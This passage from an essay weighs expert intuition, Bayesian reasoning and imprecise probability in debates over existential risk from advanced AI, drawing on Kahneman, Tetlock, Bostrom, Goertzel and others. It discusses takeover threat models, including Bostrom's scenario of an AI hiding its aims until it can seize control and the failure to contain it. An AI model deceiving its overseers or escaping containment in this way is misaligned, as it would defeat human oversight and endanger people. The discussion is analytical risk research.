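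That 0.05 gives Polanyi's view some support, because it suggests that the psychologists saw something in the profiles that a weighted sum missed. But they lost slightly more accuracy by judging similar profiles differently from one occasion to the next, as people do when they are tired or distracted. Averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings removed much of this inconsistency and raised the score to 0.35, better than the typical model. However, averaging cannot remove an error that all the judges share, and a model of a judge reproduces that error.

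These studies show that training, long experience and extra information do not by themselves make a professional's intuition accurate. Someone who defends an intuition about advanced AI by citing years in the field is citing the kind of credential that many of these clinicians had. But the studies are no reason to trust a formula about advanced AI either. Kahneman and Klein point out that a good formula needs a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, and conditions unlikely to change soon, and none of these exists for advanced AI. They also think that people do worse than formulas mainly where the cues are weak, since people given strong cues and quick feedback generally learn to use them.

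### Experience that teaches nothing, or the wrong thing

Long-range political forecasting resembles the AI dispute more closely than psychiatric diagnosis does. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about fifteen years collecting forecasts of political and economic events from highly educated, experienced experts. According to Kahneman and Klein's account of his 2005 findings, the experts were no better at long-term political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers.

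Kahneman and Klein blame the task rather than the experts for poor long-term political forecasts. The twentieth century would surely have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but nobody can say how, and they conclude that long-term political forecasting is impossible. That goes further than the evidence. Tetlock's result shows that experts' additional experience had not taught them to forecast better than newspaper readers, but newspaper readers know something too, and some broad trends may not depend on who leads a country. Later forecasting tournaments also found people who forecast well over shorter periods. Tetlock's result still counts against trusting experts' intuitions about the long-term future of AI, because it means that people can study a subject for decades without gaining any advantage in predicting its distant future.

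Experience can also make people's intuitions worse. Kahneman and Klein cite an example that the psychologist Robin Hogarth took from the physician and writer Lewis Thomas. An early twentieth-century doctor often had a hunch that a patient on his ward was about to develop typhoid. He felt these patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease. Because his hunches kept coming true, he grew more confident in them. Hogarth called settings that teach false lessons "wicked".

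The doctor's feedback looked excellent but was misleading. People who discuss advanced AI can get feedback that is misleading in a milder way when their colleagues share their intuitions. The colleagues agree quickly and clearly, but their agreement shows only what they believe.

In *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments*, Hogarth and colleagues (2015) later distinguished the setting in which people learn something from the setting in which they apply it. People can make accurate inferences only if the two match closely. This distinction fits AI research well. Engineers learn from existing systems, and when they make claims about advanced AI, they apply those lessons to systems that would differ in ability and perhaps in much else. Experience with present systems is a good guide if the differences don't matter, and much of the disagreement between Goertzel and the Institute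 was about whether they do.

### Shanteau's list

Researchers had long disagreed about whether experts were competent. In *Competence in experts*, the psychologist Shanteau (1992) attributed much of the disagreement to researchers having studied different professions. Those who found poor judgement had mostly studied people who predict behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while those who found skill had studied fields such as physics, where the object of study stays the same. Kahneman and Klein give his fuller lists, in which astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, livestock judges and grain inspectors did well, while stockbrokers, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts did badly.

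Shanteau then looked for task features that separated the groups. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) reproduces the ten pairs of features he found. The table below applies them to the Scary Idea, the claim that an AGI built without a rigorous theory of friendliness is almost certain to kill everyone.

| Experts do well | Experts do badly | The Scary Idea |
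|---|---|---|
| The thing judged stays the same | It changes | Bad: AI systems change from one year to the next |
| They judge things | They judge behaviour | Bad: the claim is about what a machine would choose to do |
| They agree on what they are looking at | They disagree | Bad: Goertzel doubted that "optimizing" would even describe such a mind |
| The problem is fairly predictable | It is less predictable | Unknown, and part of the dispute |
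| People expect some errors | People expect few | Bad: if the claim is true, the first error is fatal |
| The task repeats | It is unique | Bad: it would happen once |
| Feedback is available | It is not | Bad: none on the claim as a whole |
| Objective analysis is possible | Only subjective analysis is | Mixed: some results about ideal agents are provable, but applying them to a real machine takes judgement |
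| The problem breaks into parts | It does not | Mixed: it does, but only some parts are testable |
| Decision aids are common | They are rare | Bad: nobody has checked a decision aid against outcomes of this kind |

Armstrong and colleagues reached much the same conclusion about predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Forecasters had a clear advantage only in the row about errors, since everyone expects a forecast date to be somewhat wrong, and claims about extinction lack even that advantage.

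Counting seven bad rows out of ten is not a measurement, because the rows overlap and nobody has established how much each one matters. Test pilots work in conditions that change by the second, yet they are listed among the successful professions, presumably because an aircraft responds at once to what they do. Feedback probably matters more than most of the other rows, and Armstrong and colleagues say that expert performance drops steeply without it.

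People can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the events that lead to it, which complicates the row on predictability. Someone who watches a beginner play a grandmaster can't predict the moves but knows who will win. Muehlhauser argued similarly that a mind much better at steering the world would get its way by some means or other. If he is right, the distant future of AI is more predictable than distant politics. But the chess spectator has seen many games between strong and weak players, and nobody has seen a contest between humanity and a much more capable machine.

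### Divided expertise

A defender of expert intuition can reply that all this treats AI research as a single skill. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists because they were good at some of their tasks and bad at others. An auditor may be good at judging what a company's customers owe it but much worse at spotting fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule in most professions.

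The reply is correct, and it justifies taking many intuitions seriously. A researcher who has trained hundreds of AI models and seen within days how each turned out may well have sound intuitions about whether the next training run will fail or whether a surprising test score is a mistake. An outsider would be foolish to dismiss these intuitions because the researcher could not explain them. Armstrong and colleagues similarly argue that in a field this difficult, judgement formed by years of related work may be the best tool available.

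But divided expertise also explains how sensible people become overconfident. Kahneman was especially interested in professionals who apply what they learned from one task to another. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a firm will sell its products, and then feel equally able to judge whether its shares are underpriced. The analyst knows a lot about the firm and has often been right about it, so the confidence feels earned. An AI researcher who is usually right about training runs could become confident about the fate of humanity in the same way.

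In Klein's experience, engineers, logistics specialists and weather forecasters typically refuse to give opinions outside their area and know who to ask instead. Kahneman and Klein connect this restraint with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes. AI researchers get clear feedback when they build systems, but few suffer any consequence for a wrong opinion about the distant future. For many questions about that future, there is also no better-qualified specialist to refer people to.

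Reputation does not solve the problem either. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, define expertise partly by reproducible superior performance, and note that some researchers have instead identified experts by credentials or reputation. For a claim like the Scary Idea, nobody has any performance to reproduce. Armstrong and colleagues say they know of no evidence that people are good at choosing between competing experts by personal judgement, so a bystander to the 2012 exchange has no easy way to decide whom to trust.

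### Breaking a claim into parts

If experts are skilled at only some tasks, it makes sense to divide a large claim into smaller ones, including some they can judge well. Armstrong and colleagues recommend this, and one of Meehl's cases supports it. Skilled readers of case files rated several fairly specific factors from a client's first interview. A crude index that combined their ratings predicted the client's later progress quite well, with a correlation of 0.52 in a fresh sample of 47 people. When the same readers had to combine the information from the interviews in their heads and predict progress directly, they did no better than chance and did not agree with one another.

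For the Scary Idea to come true in the way the Institute feared, five things would have to happen. Engineers would have to build a machine whose aims differ from the ones they intended, and miss the difference until it was too late. The problem would have to persist as machines became far more capable. The machine would need a reason to get rid of people, and it would have to succeed.

Researchers can get feedback on whether training produces unintended aims, at least in present systems. They can predict how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations, then run it and check. They can also practise detection, for instance by having one team train a hidden fault into a model and another team try to find it. An intuition formed over many rounds of such work would meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions, provided the researcher recorded predictions before seeing the results.

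Researchers can test whether a problem persists across small increases in capability. They can predict how the next model will differ from the current one, then check the prediction when that model arrives. A few such predictions would be useful, but a jump to a machine far beyond human ability is much larger than any step on which the researchers have practised.

Experts get less feedback on the remaining parts. Experimenters can put a current AI system in an invented situation where harming people would help it, but its behaviour there may be a poor guide to how a much more capable machine with real power would act. Computer security specialists have well-trained intuitions about whether an attacker could break into a particular network, but nobody has trained intuitions about whether a machine could defeat all of humanity.

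Some invented numbers illustrate what this division achieves. Suppose two researchers have tested their judgement on unintended aims and on detection, and both give each part a 90% chance, assuming the earlier part holds, which makes 81% for the two together. If one researcher also gives 90% to each of the other three parts, the probability of all five is about 59%. If the other gives each of those three 30%, it is about 2%. Their trained intuitions agree, and their disagreement comes from the three parts on which neither has had any feedback.

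The exercise is still worthwhile, because feedback on one part can make the whole claim much less probable. If experiments persuaded both researchers that unintended aims had only a 5% chance of arising, neither could give this route to disaster more than a 5% chance. High confidence in the tested parts would do much less to confirm the claim. The 5% limit also applies only to the route they wrote down, and they would need more untested judgement to decide whether they had left out another.

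### An unsupported intuition may still be true

Kahneman and Klein say that without valid cues and a chance to learn them, an intuition can be correct only by luck, as when someone rightly guesses that an early reader will get excellent grades. So when these conditions are missing, a person's strong feeling that a claim is true is not a reason to believe it, and the claim must be judged on whatever other support it has.

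This matters most when someone raises the lack of feedback against only one side. A critic can fairly tell Salamon that she has no record of similar cases to support her sense that a carelessly built AGI would kill everyone. But Goertzel has no such record for his sense that a well-raised machine would turn out kind, and neither does a bystander who feels that things usually work out. Setting aside the fear does not make the reassuring view any better supported. The objection also doesn't defeat Muehlhauser's argument from the complexity of human wants, because people can examine its premises without trusting his instincts.

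Kahneman and Klein explain when an intuition deserves trust, but they give no rule for how much weight it deserves when their conditions are only partly met. For example, a researcher who has correctly predicted the behaviour of the last three generations of AI models has had some feedback on a closely related question, so it would be odd to treat this person's view of the next few generations as worthless.

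## The view that intuition is weak evidence, to be weighted by reliability

When someone's judgement has had only partial feedback, people who hold the third position treat that person's intuitions like readings from an instrument of uncertain quality. They adjust their beliefs in proportion to how reliable the intuitions are.

In *Strong intutions. Weak arguments. What to do?*, Wei Dai, the LessWrong contributor who responded to Goertzel's closing remark in 2012, suspected that bystanders already judge, without noticing, how reliable each side's intuitions are and then settle on a mixture of the two positions. They might consider what mental processes probably produced the intuitions, how many people share each one, and how accurate each person's past intuitions were. Dai wanted bystanders to look for this information deliberately and participants to provide it. When making important decisions,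 participants could also pretend to be bystanders and rely on "reliability-adjusted" intuitions instead of their raw ones.

Limiting this to important decisions is sensible. Goertzel could keep building OpenCog because of his hunch, since research benefits when people pursue different hunches. He could still use the adjusted view to decide how many precautions to take.

### How far one hunch should move a belief

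Bayes's rule gives "reliable" an exact meaning. In its odds form, the rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a bystander gives a claim a 10% chance, which is odds of 1 to 9, and an expert then reports a strong hunch that it is true. If this expert reports such a hunch for 60% of the true claims of this kind and 30% of the false ones, the likelihood ratio is 60/30, or 2. The odds become 2 to 9, and the probability rises to about 18%. If an equally reliable expert independently reports the opposite hunch, with a likelihood ratio of one half, the probability returns to 10%.

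The formula does not include how strongly the expert feels. An expert who has strong hunches in favour of 90% of true claims and 85% of false ones has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.06, so bystanders can almost ignore the hunch. If another expert has hunches in favour of only 10% of true claims and 1% of false ones, the ratio is 10, and one hunch raises the probability from 10% to 53%. The absence of a hunch is also evidence. If an expert reports no hunch for 40% of true claims and 70% of false ones, a bystander who asks and hears of no hunch should lower the probability from 10% to about 6%.

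In these terms, Kahneman and Klein hold that an intuition formed without valid cues and feedback has a likelihood ratio of about 1. The rule doesn't supply a starting probability, however. A hunch with a likelihood ratio of 2 takes one person from 10% to 18%, another from 1% to 2%, and a third from 50% to 67%.

The mixture Dai described can give a different answer from Bayes's rule. If one expert puts a claim at 90%, another puts it at 10%, and a bystander trusts them equally, the mixture is 50%. Under Bayes's rule, two opposite hunches of equal reliability cancel out and leave the bystander's initial estimate of 10% unchanged. Averaging makes more sense when each expert reports a probability that already takes all the evidence into account, while Bayes's rule is better suited to hunches that each add something new.

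Two hunches can be weighed against each other only if they are about the same claim. One commenter on Dai's post complained that some readers thought Goertzel expected any AGI to turn out friendly. But Goertzel's hunch was that an AGI of a particular design would turn out friendly if it was raised with care. A bystander who weighed the misreading against the Institute's fear would be counting an opinion that nobody in the debate held.

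### Agreement and its sources

If five experts report the hunch independently, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, the ratios multiply to 32. The odds become 32 to 9, and the probability is 78%. Independence here means that, once we know whether the claim is true, knowing one expert's hunch doesn't help us predict another's. If four of the five learned the view from the first, their reports add nothing, and the probability stays at 18%. It would be a little higher if each had checked the view before adopting it.

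Bystanders seldom know whether the experts are independent or share a source. Someone who thinks the two equally likely should give the claim a probability of 20%, which is much closer to the 18% for a shared source than to the 78% for independent experts. This is because unanimity is evidence of a shared source. Even if the claim were true, five independent experts would all have the hunch only about 8% of the time, whereas five who share a source would all have it 60% of the time. Even a bystander who began 90% sure that the experts were independent should give the claim a probability of only 31%.

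People who discuss advanced AI do share sources. Another commenter on Dai's post guessed that most people who stayed on LessWrong had acquired its intuitions by learning to think more like Yudkowsky. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports a survey that asked 91 users of LessWrong and a related forum whose views they relied on about when advanced AI would arrive. The two most common answers were themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had written a long forecast on the subject. Clarke suspected that some of the other people they named were also relying on somebody else, in which case the survey understated the copying. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* advises people who give a date to say whom they rely on, and how. This would help others avoid counting Cotra's forecast several times.

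Researchers who collect expert estimates can prevent some of the copying. In the procedure used in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), each expert studies the problem alone and writes down an estimate with reasons before the group discussion, and the experts don't have to agree afterwards. This keeps them from copying one another in the meeting, but it doesn't remove the influence of having read the same books for years.

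Selection weakens the evidence that agreement provides, even when nobody copies anyone else. Suppose a thousand researchers independently form hunches about whether advanced AI would be fatal, and 600 would feel that it is if the claim were true, compared with 300 if it were false. Those who have this hunch then join a research programme on the danger. All the programme's members will have the hunch whether or not the claim is true, so their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1. The size of the programme would be informative, but only to someone who knew how many people had considered the question and not joined. The same process could make the staff of an AI company agree that the danger is small, since people who find it frightening may refuse to work there.

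Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57 on the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, while academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Safety researchers made up only about 9% of the sample, and most came through a single fellowship in Cambridge, so an outsider should not count each of their answers as independent evidence.

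Field also found that people who knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, were less likely to think that future AI would be a tool without goals of its own (29% against 41%). Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research. But people who already find AI alarming are also more likely to read about its dangers. Field randomly assigned participants one of four short readings, including a control article that did not mention existential risk, and their opinions hardly changed. This is slight evidence for the second explanation, though a few minutes of reading is a weak test of what years of study might do.

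### Tracing what caused an intuition

Another way to judge an intuition, proposed by a commenter on Dai's post, is to ask what produced it. If people would accept the cause as evidence once somebody had stated it properly, they should treat it as an additional argument. If they would normally disregard the cause, they should treat the intuition as evidence against the claim. The commenter's example was religious belief, which some researchers trace to children's habit of seeing intention everywhere.

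The second half of this goes too far. If a coin toss had produced an expert's hunch, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and bystanders should return to the probability they held before the expert spoke. They shouldn't go lower, because a hunch produced by chance can still be true. The first half also needs a caution. Once somebody has turned the cause of a hunch into an argument, bystanders should count only the argument, or they will count the same evidence twice.

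A reader replied by quoting a stricter version of the point from the economist Robin Hanson. Suppose you believe you had an equal chance of inheriting your mother's optimism or your father's pessimism. Your optimism is then no evidence about the world, since you could just as easily have been pessimistic in the same world. To keep trusting your own outlook over your pessimistic sister's, you would have to believe that the source of yours was better connected to the facts than the source of hers.

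People on each side of the AI dispute have used this kind of reasoning against the other. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) classifies the kinds of doubt about AI risk, looks for their root causes, compares them with other kinds of scientific scepticism, and suggests ways to reduce them among AI researchers. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, Sempere (2023) still considers the risk important, but suspects that estimates such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070 result partly from which arguments people discover and pass on, and from bad habits of thought in the community that produces them. If ten people look for reasons to fear AI for every one who looks for reasons not to, the arguments for fear will be more numerous and more polished even if there are equally good reasons on both sides.

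A fairer comparison would examine both sides together. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute came close to this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In 2023 they brought together 11 people who were worried about AI risk and 11 who were sceptical of it. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range probability forecasts. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

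The researchers traced much of this gap to different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the observation that when a more intelligent species such as humans arrived, less intelligent ones such as large mammals often died out. Both pass the commenter's test, because each generalises from real cases that other people can examine and dispute. Other possible causes would fail it. The sceptics may have been more conscientious, since they met deadlines more often and spent more time on each question, and some early reviewers guessed that the worried group was more open to new experience, but neither trait has any obvious connection with what a machine will do. The influence of personal contacts is harder to classify. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and other members of the effective altruism movement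 had recommended the worried participants. Members of both groups also said they would change their own forecasts considerably if their peers changed theirs. The researchers thought this was probably because a trusted peer's change of mind would point to surprising new information, but people in such a group may also be passing the same opinion back and forth.

Tracing an intuition's causes works best when people apply it to both sides, or to themselves. But people cannot report the reasoning behind an intuition, so anyone who says what produced it is offering a theory, and it is easy to invent an unflattering theory about an opponent. Both sides of the 2012 exchange had professional motives to believe what they did. That is a reason to lower both likelihood ratios, but it doesn't settle which to lower more.

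### Baum and colleagues weigh Bostrom against Goertzel

Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, weighted the views of two experts, Bostrom and Goertzel, in this way. They listed six conditions that would all have to hold for advanced AI to cause a global catastrophe, and multiplied their probabilities. For convenience they treated three conditions as certain: that an AI could improve itself to superintelligence, that somebody creates such an AI, and that nothing deters it from acting dangerously. Bostrom and Goertzel disagreed about the other three.

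Bostrom and Goertzel disagreed about whether people would fail to contain an AI. Bostrom warned that a moderately capable AI might hide its real aims until it was strong enough to take control. Goertzel thought this deception would be so hard to keep up that the AI would give itself away before then. They also disagreed about whether people would fail to give it safe goals. Bostrom thought human values were much harder to build in than simple goals, whereas Goertzel noted that AI systems were getting better at learning complicated things. Finally, Bostrom expected an AI to protect whatever goals it had, while Goertzel thought very intelligent minds might converge on values such as joy, growth and choice. He admitted that even these values might permit things we would find abhorrent.

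| Condition | Probability on Bostrom's view | Probability on Goertzel's view | Weight given to Bostrom | Weighted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People fail to contain the AI | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.51 |
| People fail to give it safe goals | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| It fails to give itself safe goals | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.905 |

Multiplying the figures in the last column gives a 25% chance of catastrophe. Equal weights give 26%, Bostrom's figures alone give 51%, and Goertzel's alone give 10%. The order of the steps also matters, since a bystander who trusts both men equally but averages their final answers, rather than their answers on each condition, gets about 31%.

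Baum and colleagues inferred these probabilities from Bostrom's and Goertzel's writings and chose the weights by their own tentative judgement of the arguments. For example, they gave Bostrom a weight of only 0.1 on containment, partly because the AI systems of 2017 were nowhere near able to outwit people with elaborate lies. They did not consult either man's record, so the weights do not reflect the reliability of the people making the arguments, which Dai had asked bystanders to consider.

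They acknowledged that both experts could be wrong, that allowing for other positions could move the answer almost anywhere between 0 and 1, and that some of the estimates could be off by several orders of magnitude. They also thought that 25% was probably too high, because they had assumed without justification that somebody would create a self-improving AI. If the chance of that were one in five, the 25% would fall to 5%. Changing the weights given to the two experts could only move the answer between 10% and 51%, so the choice of whom to trust mattered less than the assumption that somebody would create such an AI, which the experts were not debating.

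Baum and colleagues thought there was more to learn from the details than from the total, and one of their examples supports this. Bostrom favoured keeping an AI in strict isolation, while Goertzel favoured an open project. Strict isolation makes an AI easier to contain but may give it fewer chances to learn human values. Someone who divides the risk this way can see that the choice depends on how much isolation helps containment and how much it interferes with learning, and can investigate each.

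### Where the reliability figures would come from

Measuring an expert's likelihood ratio requires a list of settled claims and a record of which ones the expert had a hunch about beforehand. No claims about what advanced AI will do have been settled, so the ratio can't be measured for them. How much this matters depends on how many hunches a bystander wants to combine. The table below starts from a probability of 10%, as before.

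| Likelihood ratio of each hunch | After one hunch | After five independent hunches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 1.1 | 11% | 15% |
| 1.5 | 14% | 46% |
| 2 | 18% | 78% |
| 3 | 25% | 96% |

Misjudging the ratio for one hunch does little damage to a bystander's final estimate, but the errors compound as hunches are combined. With five hunches, a bystander who is unsure whether each ratio is 1.1 or 3 cannot tell whether the final probability should be 15% or 96%. The method is therefore least dependable when many experts agree, which is when people are most inclined to feel sure.

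The obvious substitute is a person's accuracy on other questions. One participant in the discussion of Dai's post recalled that Goertzel had run an AGI company with more than 100 employees during the dot-com boom and had thought it was close to success. Yudkowsky had not expected large neural networks to take AI as far as they did. One miss each is too little to calculate either man's reliability from. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which covers a tournament with 169 participants, reports almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-range questions and how large they thought the long-term risks were. So a bystander who gave more weight to the accurate forecasters would have had little reason to move towards either side.

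*Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026), a paper on ordinary computer security, multiplies each expert's estimate by a self-reported expertise score. The researchers admitted that arithmetic on such scores is not valid and called it a practical compromise. The compromise would be worse for advanced AI, because Kahneman's officer assessments showed that people can be very confident in judgements that predict almost nothing.

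Weather forecasters combine several models and give more weight to the ones that have predicted well. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, recommend a similar approach for AI risk, drawing on a workshop of 22 experts. Forecasters can check their models against each day's weather, but Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that experts struggle to give informed judgements without earlier data to calibrate on, and that nobody has solved the problem of checking such estimates against the truth.

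*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) also discusses replacing scarce human experts with language models that play the part of experts. It describes a panel of this kind that was tested on general forecasting questions with known answers and was better calibrated than the human forecasts used for comparison. That is useful evidence about general questions, but it does not establish how reliable the panel would be on questions about advanced AI. Simulated experts that run on the same model also share its training data, so agreement among five of them is much like agreement among five people who all learned from one source.

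Without measured figures for reliability, participants have to supply their own, and they seem to favour themselves. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion, with incentives to share good arguments, did not materially change the views of either specialists or superforecasters. If each side had considered the other equally reliable, as Dai's proposal would often require, they should have moved much closer together. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 experts, also found sharp disagreement about the probability of catastrophic outcomes. It suggested that adversarial collaboration, in which opponents investigate their disagreement together, might succeed where its own method had not. But the 2023 study of worried and sceptical participants was an adversarial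 collaboration, and most of the disagreement remained.

A more promising idea is to track how experts change their minds. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute now questions the same panel of experts repeatedly, which may help identify those who respond best to new evidence. This approach would give experts credit for learning from events even when their original hunches were wrong. But it would still measure their responses to news about present systems, so readers of the forecasts would have to judge how far that skill extends to machines much more capable than any the panel has seen.

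## The view that these claims support no definite probability

If nobody can measure how reliable an intuition about advanced AI is, perhaps nobody should turn it into a definite probability. Some people who hold this fourth position say only that governments should not act on such probabilities. Others, mostly philosophers, make the stronger claim that a careful person should not hold a single probability even in private.

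### Where a forecaster's number could come from

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI. They don't object to academics making such forecasts or companies using them, but they think a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons. If it bans the open release of AI models because somebody put the risk at 10%, the people harmed by the ban can ask where the 10% came from. Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can answer by pointing to past cases, deducing the figure from a theory, or asking for trust, and that none of these works for extinction from AI.

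Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20% or so. For AI, people have proposed comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these cases shows whether anyone will build "superintelligence" or lose control of it. They admit that the difference from car insurance is one of degree, since an analyst always chooses the comparison partly by intuition. This also applies to their own comparisons. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) likens AI to electricity and the internet and objects to treating it as a separate species.

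Theory works well for asteroids. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can work out how much rarer impacts become as their energy rises, and extend the pattern to sizes nobody has seen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. The nearest equivalent for AI is a calculation that assumes a machine would need about as much computation as a human brain. Even if that assumption were right, the calculation would bear on when engineers could build such a machine, not on whether they would lose control of it.

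That leaves trust in the forecaster's judgement, and on this question experts and superforecasters give very different figures. Narayanan and Kapoor add that even a long record would hardly reveal a habit of overstating small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about, and these probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. One always reports the true probability. The other does the same unless it is below 1%, in which case she reports 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. Under the logarithmic score, which punishes confident mistakes heavily, each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of coming out ahead. Under the Brier score, another standard measure, each would need about a trillion.

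These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, and only one question in a hundred concerns an event rare enough to distinguish them. If both answered the same questions, all with true probabilities below 1%, the logarithmic score would probably distinguish them after roughly a thousand questions. Researchers could therefore detect the habit by deliberately collecting questions about rare events. But nobody has a thousand settled questions that resemble the end of humanity, so the practical conclusion still holds.

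The scoring rules may also encourage high answers. Under a logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinitely bad score. A forecaster who finds 0.01% and 10% equally plausible expects to score best by reporting the average, about 5%, which is half the higher figure but 500 times the lower one.

Narayanan and Kapoor mention in a footnote that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but they set these aside. They argue that people who want restrictions rely on high estimates and so have to defend them. This is a reasonable rule about who must justify a law, but it isn't evidence that the risk is small. They also wrote that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and promised to argue for this later. One reader replied, correctly, that uncertainty applies to both sides. A claim about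 how restrictions would change the chance of extinction needs past cases or a tested theory as much as any other.

### Policies that do not wait for a number

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to avoid restrictions and instead choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. For example, repairing the software of hospitals and power stations protects them from ordinary criminals as well as from any future machine. The same reader asked whether the policies should also be good if the risk is high. That is a harder test, since better software might make little difference against a machine far more capable than its makers.

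Another reader pointed out that a government needs to know how much a policy would change the risk. With asteroids, it can compare acting with doing nothing. AI has no such baseline, because it exists only through human effort, and companies already try to make their systems controllable to sell them. A single probability of doom combines the danger with guesses about how people will respond to it.

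Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, build on the idea of policies that work across many estimates. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI improves. They favour a broad set of defences, and think the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and want to test for it by repeatedly giving AI agents long, open-ended research projects. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced.

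Such tests could give early warning without people first having to agree on the chance of extinction. Someone would still have to decide which results should cause alarm, and a system that fails at open-ended research this year may succeed next year.

In a later comment on Anthropic's measurements of its own AI use, Narayanan suggested that closed-loop self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems with no human steps in between, is a better target for regulation than computing power or expected harm. This is in tension with the 2024 advice to reject restrictions on AI development, since a rule against closed loops would be such a restriction. But the rule is easier to justify to people who disagree about doom, because an inspector could find out whether a company runs such a loop, and because the rule rests on the fairly modest claim that people who still do some of the work have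 a chance to notice when something goes wrong.

### A range in place of a number

When evidence is too poor to support a single probability, philosophers and statisticians can use an imprecise probability, which is a range of probabilities. Someone using this range treats every probability in it as compatible with the evidence and favours none. On the usual decision rule, one option is better than another only if it has a higher expected value under every probability in the range.

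Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would avert a loss of 50 if some claim about advanced AI is true. If the probability of the claim is *p*, the expected gain from taking the precaution is

50*p* − 1,

which is positive whenever *p* exceeds 1/50, or 2%. Someone who puts the claim at 5% expects to gain 1.5 units and should pay. Someone whose range runs from 0.1% to 20% expects anything from a loss of 0.95 to a gain of 9, and gets no verdict. New evidence would help only if it raised the bottom of the range above 2% or brought the top below it.

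The same person still gets clear answers about other precautions. One that costs 0.04 is worth taking at any probability above 0.08%, which covers the whole range. One that costs 12 is worth taking only above 24%, which is higher than any probability in the range. The person is left undecided only about precautions that cost between 0.05 and 10, although these may well include most of the measures that people argue about.

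Giving a range is not always more cautious than giving a single figure. The Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders cited Hinton's concern amid calls to curb AI development. All of Hinton's range lies above 2%, so it supports the precaution as firmly as a single figure of 15% would. The ends of a range also need justification, and a person who can't defend 5% may find it just as hard to defend bounds of 0.1% and 20%.

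Some theorists choose by comparing worst cases. If the probability is 20%, doing nothing has an expected loss of 10 units, against 1 for the precaution, so this rule favours the precaution. But the result then depends only on the top of the range, which any sufficiently frightening story might push up. A very large loss can have a similar effect. If the loss were 50 million units, the precaution would be worth taking at any probability above one in 50 million, and almost any story would be enough to justify it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment makes it rational to believe in God.

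### Cluelessness about the distant future

The precaution in the example has one drawback and one benefit, but a real precaution would have effects for centuries. *Cluelessness* (Greaves 2016) distinguishes two kinds of ignorance about such effects. Helping a stranger across the road illustrates the first. It delays traffic by a few seconds, which may change when couples meet and which children are born. One of those children's descendants could become a tyrant or stop one. We have no more reason to expect the bad outcome than the good one, so it seems fair to assume they cancel out.

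Greaves thinks other cases are harder. Saving children from malaria changes the size of a population, and there are serious reasons to think this helps later generations and serious reasons to think it harms them. These reasons differ in kind, so nobody can assume they cancel out. A pause in AI development poses the same difficulty. It would give safety researchers time, but it might also let a less careful developer catch up, and either effect could last as long as humanity does.

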